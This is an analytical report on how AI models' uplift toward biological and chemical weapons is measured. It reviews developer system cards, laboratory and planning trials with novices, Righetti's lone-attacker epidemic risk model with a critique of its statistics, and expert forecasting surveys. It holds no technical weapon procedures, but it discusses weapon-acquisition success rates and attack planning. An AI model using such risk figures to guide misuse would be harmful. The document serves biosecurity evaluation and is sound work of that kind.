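
### How Anthropic judged later models

For later models, Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests, which fit into the days or few weeks that, according to METR, a company typically has between finishing a model and planning its release. Anthropic has also run some trials with scientists. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone, and no plan was fully viable.

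Anthropic had previously been unable to rule out that its models could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. By September 2026, it had stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its best model could do so. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare expertise required for a novel weapon.

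Three weeks later the company assessed Claude Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the two models differed only modestly across a set of evaluations, and that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1. Such comparisons are quick and fairly sensitive to sudden jumps in ability. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 in the same direction.

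Another developer, Reflection, ran a planning trial in November 2026 to compare its model, Beam, with another company's model, Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus using one of the two models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that fewer plans written with Beam scored any marks, and that the best of them scored lower than the best written with Kimi K3. The sample was small, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison is relevant to Beam's marginal risk because Kimi K3 was already available. However, the trial had no group using only the internet, so it can't show how much either model adds to what people could already do without one.

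### Amazon's trial and the evidence on chemistry

Far less public evidence exists on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card covers chemical risks in less than a page and biological risks in more than five. OpenAI uses its biology results to indicate chemical capability. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes Claude Opus 4.6 as highly knowledgeable in both subjects, but knowledge scores have the same limits in chemistry as in biology.

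In the main public trial, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without help from an AI model that had not yet been released. For the first three types of attack, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists then marked the plans without knowing which involved AI.

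The trial tested whether the model helped people create a plan and whether it helped them improve an existing one. One group wrote plans with the model from the start. Another group wrote plans without it, then revised them with it on a second day. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the gain on some measure was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the measure's range, and appeared in both comparisons.

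Only the radiological plans met that standard. The model improved the practical side of existing chemical plans, such as avoiding the police, but not their science. It gave no material uplift in biology. The model could still have helped, because a model that helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would fail the test.

The specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. Yet technical quality in chemistry showed no measurable gain, possibly because people could find enough of the chemistry online. This result is a reason not to infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers.

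The specialists also estimated how likely the AI-assisted plans were to cause mass casualties. Their estimates averaged 11% for chemical plans and 2.6% for biological ones, using the lower figure where technical and operational experts differed. Nobody carried out the plans, so these figures are opinions about written plans. They are also conditional on someone attempting an attack, which is one of several reasons a test result can't be read as a yearly probability.

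A single planning trial of one developer's model is weak evidence for any rating of chemical risk. All the laboratory trials below test biology, so there is no comparable public evidence on whether AI helps people do chemistry.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

The first laboratory trials were very small. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic biology procedures, and those with Claude did no better than those with the internet alone. All of them did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to help. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory and found no statistically significant effect.

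The research organisation Active Site then ran a trial large enough to be informative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts.

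The participants worked on five tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them objectives and safety training but no technical instruction. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure as success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

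Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the control rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but fewer participants succeeded. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

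Other measures suggested some benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

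Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence" that AI had no large effect. This seems right for the models it tested. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models of that generation, without the filters that block dangerous requests. GPT-5 arrived partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the trial can't show what effect the models of late 2026 would have.

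The conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Participants had a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would need to obtain, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they were inexperienced AI users. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A determined attacker would presumably learn to use the tools better.

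### Why AI did not help more

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, used participants' conversations with the models to study the DNA assembly task. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials for it, and 56 of them appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. This suggests that the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill.

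The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, so the success rate for the practical work may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

Choosing the materials was a computational problem on which the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The 41% is probably an upper bound for novices in general, since those who got the first part right may also have been more careful at the bench.

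Repeating the trial would be feasible but slow. It cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology benchmarks. The larger obstacle was the work, which took four people over a year. Developers released four leading models while the participants were still in the laboratory. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. This would work only for models that a company can restrict after release. A developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, after publishing them.

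The published trials measured different things, so their results can't be averaged:

| Trial | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams; attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people; biological threat tasks on paper | Mild gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 people; basic laboratory work | No sign of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10; weapon acquisition plans | 2.53 times the control score with Opus 4, 1.70 with Sonnet 4 |
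| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 people; laboratory work | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices; computer-based biology | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices; eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core tasks |
| Anthropic, 2026 | PhD-level biologists; plans | 0.64 with Mythos Preview, 0.37 without |
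| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts; CBRN attack plans | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | Small group of novices; virus reconstruction plans | Beam helped less than Kimi K3 |

The positive results for biology all come from work on paper or at a computer. None of the three laboratory trials found a significant effect on its main measure, but two of them had ten participants or fewer.

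### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People interpret this gap differently depending on how important they think tacit knowledge is, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. An experienced biologist, for example, can often see that cells are unhealthy before any instrument confirms it. If making a weapon depends on such skill, a chatbot's written advice will not help a novice much.

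Many specialists have seen expertise and tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues, citing Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, call it one of the most important historical barriers, although they believe AI may be lowering it. The Active Site trial offers some support for this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including AI models, perhaps because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it.

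Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND. They argue from worked examples that existing models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. These examples show that a model can give the guidance, but not how often a novice who followed it would succeed, which the trials try to measure.

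In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio post, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) think that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to follow a whole procedure reliably and years to be able to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it.

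Their evidence that basic skills are common includes the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international synthetic biology competition each year. But most of these people had teachers and a supportive institution, so the figures are a better guide to how many trained people exist than to what an isolated beginner could do.

The Active Site control group tests this more directly. More than half of its members learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher or AI, although the researchers had expected the tacit knowledge involved to make the task difficult. Yet only one person in fifteen completed all three core tasks. Individual techniques seem to be a weaker barrier than many people assumed, but completing a series of them remains hard. The trial can't show how much of that difficulty comes from tacit knowledge,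 because the reanalysis traced part of it to bad advice.

Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory called AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still had to set up the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and did not test whether a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

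## Turning biological test results into a yearly probability

A laboratory trial can show how many novices complete a task with AI help. Estimating the chance of an attack in a given year also requires knowing how many people might try, how many of them would avoid being caught, and how often an attack would do great harm. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) is the fullest public attempt to estimate these numbers. GovAI published it, and Anthropic cites it in its February 2026 risk report.

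Luca Righetti, who also worked on the Active Site trial, estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI could coach science graduates through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack.

### One scenario and six parameters

The model covers only attacks in which a "lone wolf" makes and releases a virus that spreads from person to person and kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti defines a lone wolf as one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. He chose lone wolves partly because they are among the attackers least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

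The model multiplies six parameters:

1. The number of people with a given level of education and enough money to buy equipment.
2. The share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
3. The share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, without being caught or otherwise stopped.
4. The share who would try in a given year, which Righetti defines as putting in at least a month of effort.
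5. The chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
6. The number of deaths if it does.

Parameters 1 to 3 give the number of people who could make a virus. Including parameters 4 and 5 gives the yearly probability of an epidemic, and including parameter 6 gives expected deaths per year. Righetti estimated parameters 1 to 4 separately for three groups: people with PhDs in hands-on laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called "graduates" below), and everyone else with enough money.

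### From the baseline to the AI scenario

The AI scenario starts from two hypothetical study results. In a randomised trial, the best AI models raise the share of graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%. In a planning study, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". By comparison, teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an early planning trial that RAND ran.

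The table shows Righetti's figures, with 90% credible intervals in brackets. Where a cell has three values, they are for PhDs, graduates and others, in that order.

| | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share with the skill | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Share who overcome practical obstacles | 67% / 26% / 26% | Unchanged |
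| People who would try, per million a year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic after release | 20% | Unchanged |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Unchanged |
| **People who could make a virus** | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| **Yearly probability of an epidemic** | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–13%) |
| **Expected deaths a year** | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

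The summary tables in the original label the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the figures are the shares who would succeed.

The rise from 1% to 11% for graduates is the only change in the right-hand column that comes directly from the hypothetical laboratory trial. Righetti chose the others by judgement. He doubled the success rate of PhDs because a tool that helps graduates would probably help PhDs too. He also doubled the share of graduates and others who would try, since more people might attempt an attack if they expected it to work.

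The planning study doesn't change any figure in the model. Righetti assumed that AI advice would help people past the practical obstacles, but that the people reaching this stage would be less exceptional than before, and that these two effects would roughly cancel out.

In the scenario, the number of people who could make a virus rises eleven-fold, but the probability of an epidemic rises only seven-fold because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk. PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted, but Righetti assumed that they are far more skilled than graduates and ten times as likely to try. AI doubles the number of PhDs who could succeed, but most of the people it adds to the total come from groups that are less likely to try.

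Righetti also modelled a more severe scenario, in which AI or another tool helps identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic. The yearly probability rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year (4,000–985,000), mainly because he assumed the average epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Righetti produced the intervals with a Monte Carlo simulation, a way of multiplying uncertain quantities. The computer picks a random value for each parameter, choosing plausible values more often than implausible ones, and multiplies the values to get one possible answer. Righetti repeated this 100,000 times. The median is the middle answer, and the 90% credible interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5% and highest 5% of answers.

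This procedure shows how much uncertainty the inputs produce together, but it can't correct errors in them. If Righetti's range for one input is too high or too low, the final interval will be wrong too.

The table's central values don't multiply to its published figure for expected deaths because the table mixes averages with medians. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, almost twice the published 2,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quantity is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Its median is 10 and its average is 37. The product of two such independent quantities has a median of 100 and an average of 1,369. Multiplying the median of one by the average of the other gives 370, which is neither the median nor the average of the product.

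Deaths in an epidemic are skewed in the same way. Righetti's range runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and the distribution he used has a median of about 1 million. Its average is 2.5 million because a few very large epidemics pull it up. But his figure of 2,000 expected deaths is a median, as he says at one point in the report. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500, which is much closer to that figure.

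Adding the medians for separate groups also doesn't give the median for the total. Righetti's median estimates for the yearly probability of an attack are 0.35% from PhDs, 0.1% from graduates and 0.05% from others. These sum to 0.5%, but his combined median is 1%, because a high value for any one group is enough to make the total high.

A median gives little weight to the rare, enormous outcomes that count heavily in expected harm. The published intervals are so wide that the mean of the simulated results is probably several times the median in both scenarios. Righetti's headline figure of 12,000 additional deaths a year is the difference between two medians, so it probably understates the additional expected harm that his assumptions imply.

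### Where the inputs come from

Righetti rated the evidence "high" for the number of people and the number of deaths, "medium" for the practical obstacles, and "low" for the other three parameters.

To estimate the number of people, he started with the roughly 3,000 relevant PhDs and 435,000 science degrees that American universities award each year. He then adjusted for older graduates and for people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the whole world.

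To estimate deaths, he used data on natural epidemics, which is plentiful and includes records going back to 1600. There is no data on deliberate epidemics. The average depends heavily on the largest epidemics. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1–4.5 million deaths, but this falls to 0.4–1.1 million without the epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

The evidence on skill is much weaker. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed using online resources and courses. He found only one explicit estimate in the literature, in which 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. He also used *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues,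 2025), which surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts). Their answers implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates.

As a check, Righetti looked at error rates in other skilled work, such as surgery and gliding. These comparisons gave success rates for novices from about zero to 85%, so they ruled out very little. He settled on 20% for PhDs and 1% for graduates.

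The skill estimates also depend on how long people would keep trying. Based on terrorist case studies and the survey, Righetti assumed that about half of attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month would continue for a year. Yet the survey answers implied that most graduates who succeeded would have kept going for at least a year. AI would therefore have to speed up the work a great deal to help the larger number who give up within three to six months.

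Righetti used records of past plots to account for the practical obstacles. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 45% succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 out of 48 succeeded. He took assassination plots against American presidents as a lower bound (2 of 32 injured or killed the target) and major heists as an upper bound (18 of 23 succeeded).

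Righetti then adjusted the figures upwards, because somebody who has mastered difficult laboratory work is probably more capable than average in other ways. Touzet and colleagues found that much published work on AI risk leaves out this kind of dependency, and Righetti deserves credit for including it. However, he used judgement instead of a formal correlation, and the result is unclear because the text gives an adjusted figure of 50% for graduates, while the tables use 26%.

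The chance of an epidemic is the hardest input for outsiders to check. Righetti multiplied three probabilities: that some known virus could cause an epidemic (40%), that the attacker would choose it (50%), and that it would then spread (80%). The product is 16%, which he rounded to about 20%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and withheld some details because they are sensitive. Survey respondents divided into two camps on whether a suitable virus is known, so the survey was little help.

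### How many people would try

Nobody has ever caused an epidemic in this way, so there is no direct record of how many people would try. Righetti first looked at people who had sought other kinds of biological weapons, which suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates. He also looked at mass shootings, serial killings, suicides by airline pilots and plots to assassinate American presidents. He thought epidemic terrorism was probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but worried that the records missed many attempts. In the end he assumed it was about as common as the publicly known assassination plots.

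The report gives two different rates for those plots. The main text converts the 32 known plots since the Second World War into about 0.1 per million people a year, while the appendix gives one per 400 million people a year, about a fortieth of that rate. The appendix's arithmetic is right, because the plots occurred over nearly eighty years in a population that averaged about 175 million adults.

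The appendix's best estimate for epidemic terrorism itself is one serious attempt a year per billion people, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The model instead uses 0.03 per million for graduates, or one in 33 million, which is above that range. Righetti does not reconcile the two figures. The yearly probability from graduates is proportional to this rate, so using the appendix's best estimate would reduce it to about a thirtieth of the model's result.

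The rate could also be too low, because police foil some plots without publicising them and other would-be attackers give up before anyone notices. For example, public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, over 30 times the public rate.

The assumption that PhDs are ten times as likely as graduates to attempt an attack is also disputable. In its favour, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks was a professional anthrax researcher, and experts may be more aware that such an attack is possible. But when Righetti later asked reviewers about the model, four suggested that people with technical degrees would be less likely to turn to terrorism, and two suggested they would be more likely.

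### Which inputs drive the result

Righetti attributes most of the width of the baseline intervals to uncertainty about how many PhDs would try and how bad the worst epidemics would be. His 90% interval for each spans a factor of 100, while his interval for how many PhDs there are spans a factor of 10.

He also varied the inputs for graduates to see how the result changed:

- If their laboratory success rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year.
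- If the share who would try rises to one per million and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 33,000.
- If both happen together, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

A trial of laboratory skills can only inform the first of these changes. No existing trial measures whether AI would also make more people want to attempt an attack. Righetti warned that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate, but three of his reviewers thought that raising the estimated number of people who would try was too speculative.

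The seven-fold increase is less sensitive than the probabilities themselves to errors in the chance of an epidemic or the number of deaths. Both scenarios use the same values for these, so an error in either would leave the ratio much the same. The ratio still depends on the assumed gain in skill and on how willing graduates are to try compared with PhDs.

### The review by experts and superforecasters

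In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review the model. He tried to include experts who had published different views. Reviewers read a draft of his reasoning, gave a range for every parameter, and saw the result of multiplying their ranges together. They then gave a final estimate, which could differ from the model's. They were advised to spend about five hours on the task.

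| | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly probability of an epidemic** | | |
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–13%) |
| Median of all reviewers | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Median of the six experts | 0.2% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.08%–4.3%) |
| **Expected deaths a year** | | |
| Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Median of all reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
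| Median of the six experts | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The medians are close to Righetti's, but this only weakly supports his estimate. The eleven reviewers saw the figures in his draft before giving their own, and people estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to stay near a number they have just been shown. The reviewers could also revise their answers after seeing a summary of one another's. For both reasons, they probably agreed more than they would have working independently.

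The reviewers also disagreed considerably with one another, which the medians don't show. For some parameters, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. The reviewers were less convinced than Righetti that AI would make a large difference. Their median for the number of people able to make a virus rose from 75,000 to 350,000, less than five-fold, and their median for expected annual deaths rose by 2,000, compared with his 12,000. One reviewer wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor".

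The survey by Williams and colleagues is a better check, because its respondents gave their forecasts without seeing Righetti's estimates. On the closest questions, their median estimate of the risk rose from about 0.3% to about 2% a year. Righetti suggests their baseline may be higher than his partly because it includes laboratory accidents. The survey is not fully independent either, since he was one of its authors and used its answers to help set several of his parameters.

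### Comparing the assumed trial with a real one

The AI scenario describes what would follow if a trial found a gain of 10 percentage points, but doesn't estimate how likely that finding is. In the largest real trial, Hong and colleagues found no gain in the share of novices who completed the core tasks, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

The two trials also differ too much for the real result to be used directly in the model. Righetti's hypothetical participants all have science degrees and spend three months on one complete project, while the real participants were mostly undergraduates who spent eight weeks on separate tasks. Righetti's control group is allowed to use AI models from 2023, but the real control group had only the internet. A complete project is harder than its parts, but Righetti's participants would have better training and more time, so it is hard to say which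 trial would show the larger gain.

The real trial tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since concluded that its best model can meaningfully help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Brent and McKelvey argue that flawed assessments have exaggerated the importance of hands-on skill. If they are right, the 1% baseline for graduates is too low. But no published trial has measured the gain from a late-2026 model in percentage points, so nobody knows whether the baseline or the AI scenario better describes the present.

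### Other attackers, other weapons and safeguards

The model leaves out states, terrorist organisations, accidents, chemical weapons, and biological agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax. For example, it would exclude Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and released sarin gas, because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

Righetti therefore suggests that his result might be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities. Including other attackers and weapons could only increase his estimate. But the true total could still be below his 1% figure for lone attackers if he has overestimated how many people would try.

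Righetti also compared his results with official thresholds and concluded that the AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths. However, that definition concerns the size of a harm, while his 14,000 deaths a year is a long-run average for an event that would not happen in most years. Any epidemic in his model kills more than 10,000 people, so it would meet the definition however unlikely it was. The comparison with Britain's National Risk Register is more informative because the register also grades likelihood. If its likelihood bands applied to a single year, Righetti's interval of 0.15% to 13% would cover parts of four of the five bands.

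Righetti acknowledges most of these problems. He says the model's weakest evidence is on how many people would try and which viruses could cause an epidemic. He does not expect further research to narrow the estimate of how many people would try by much, although governments with secret intelligence may be able to do better. He also notes that rare events give few chances to check forecasts against outcomes, and that people will have to make decisions about AI despite some uncertainty that no analysis can remove.

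Finally, the AI scenario assumes that developers have added no new safeguards. Righetti made this assumption to help decision-makers judge what safeguards would be worth. Using a US government value of about $8.75 million per life, he put the cost of 12,000 additional deaths at roughly $100 billion a year. He expected that filtering models' answers, removing dangerous material from training data, and restricting who can use a model could reduce the risk substantially, but he did not estimate by how much. His 1% is therefore not an estimate of the risk from models released with such protections.

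## Forecasts from experts, and how accurate they have been

Righetti had no records for several of his inputs, so he took some of them partly from a survey. Most estimates of AI catastrophe have to do something similar. Writing about nuclear deterrence in *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, Booker likewise says that when an event is very rare, expert judgement may be the only source of information for long periods.

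Three large studies published since 2025 have collected forecasts of AI-related disasters, and their central estimates range from 0.08% to 70%. Much of this spread is because the studies cover different events over different periods, but some disagreement remains. Where the outcome is already known, forecasters have made large errors in both directions.

### How experts put a probability on something unprecedented

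Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. The organisers define an event precisely enough that people could later agree whether it happened, and set the period the forecast covers. They choose a panel and ask each member for a probability, ideally with a range and the reasons behind it. Panel members often start from the record of something similar, such as past terrorist plots, and adjust for the differences.

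Some questions are conditional, such as how likely an epidemic would be if AI could do a particular task. The difference between the conditional and unconditional answers shows how much respondents think the task matters.

A Delphi study adds further rounds, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and anonymous reasons. This helps remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question, but it can pull people towards the majority.

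The organisers also have to choose how to combine the answers. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%. The median is 0.5%, which hides the fifth expert's concern. The mean is 4.3%, almost entirely because of that one expert, and reporting it can make a minority view look like the view of the whole panel.

### The 2025 survey on epidemics

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), summarises the survey that Righetti drew on. In the survey, Williams and colleagues questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

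Respondents estimated the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that in early 2026 AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's troubleshooting benchmark. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

That was one of thirteen scenarios. In another, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. This is slightly lower than the figure for a written test, which is strange because making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic. The medians are imprecise, so the difference may be noise, but the experts don't seem to have distinguished very finely between kinds of dangerous AI.

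In the influenza scenario, the forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The version that Williams and colleagues describe in more detail also required the most advanced models to be proprietary, so that outsiders could not download and alter them. In the experts' opinion, these measures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but nobody had yet put them in place together.

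### The 2026 panel on large and small disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

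Respondents most often expected such an event to result from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They mentioned military systems next most often, and transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. The 62% is therefore mostly a forecast of events other than biological attacks.

The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how quickly AI improves by 2030:

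| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes this as roughly a five-fold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelve-fold.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. It covered 24 types of AI risk. Experts rated only the types they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each type.

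For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Assuming that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

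The figure for weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. The figure for "dangerous capabilities", an overlapping category, was 21.5%. Both fell to about 12% if governments and companies were assumed to make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave even false information that AI systems spread by accident a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the figures to conclude that at least one of the catastrophes is very likely, because the risks are probably correlated and they did not ask the experts about them jointly.

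### How far definitions, panels and wording explain the gaps

| Study | Harm | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | One year, 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists (expert medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | 62% (expert median), 70% (superforecaster median) |
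| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | To 2050 | 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress (expert medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks (means) |

The widest gap between forecasts comes from the size of the harm being forecast. The FRI panel's experts gave a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths, but between 1% and 5% for one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date. That is more than 800 million people, or about 16 million times the lower threshold.

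The period a forecast covers also matters. A constant risk of 1.5% a year would come to about 7% over five years and 31% over 25.

Neither of these explains the Delphi results. The FRI panel's experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven event by 2050, and thought that if one happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21% by late 2030 for weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50 deaths. Their estimate should be the lower of the two, because it covers a larger harm from fewer causes over a slightly shorter period.

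The wording probably explains much of this. Both studies used a figure of $100 billion, but FRI asked about an event, while the Delphi question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, asked about harm from a type of risk over five years. A respondent to the Delphi question could reasonably add up losses from thousands of small incidents. If cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, the estimate Anterola and colleagues use, AI would only have to cause 4% of the damage over five years to reach $100 billion.

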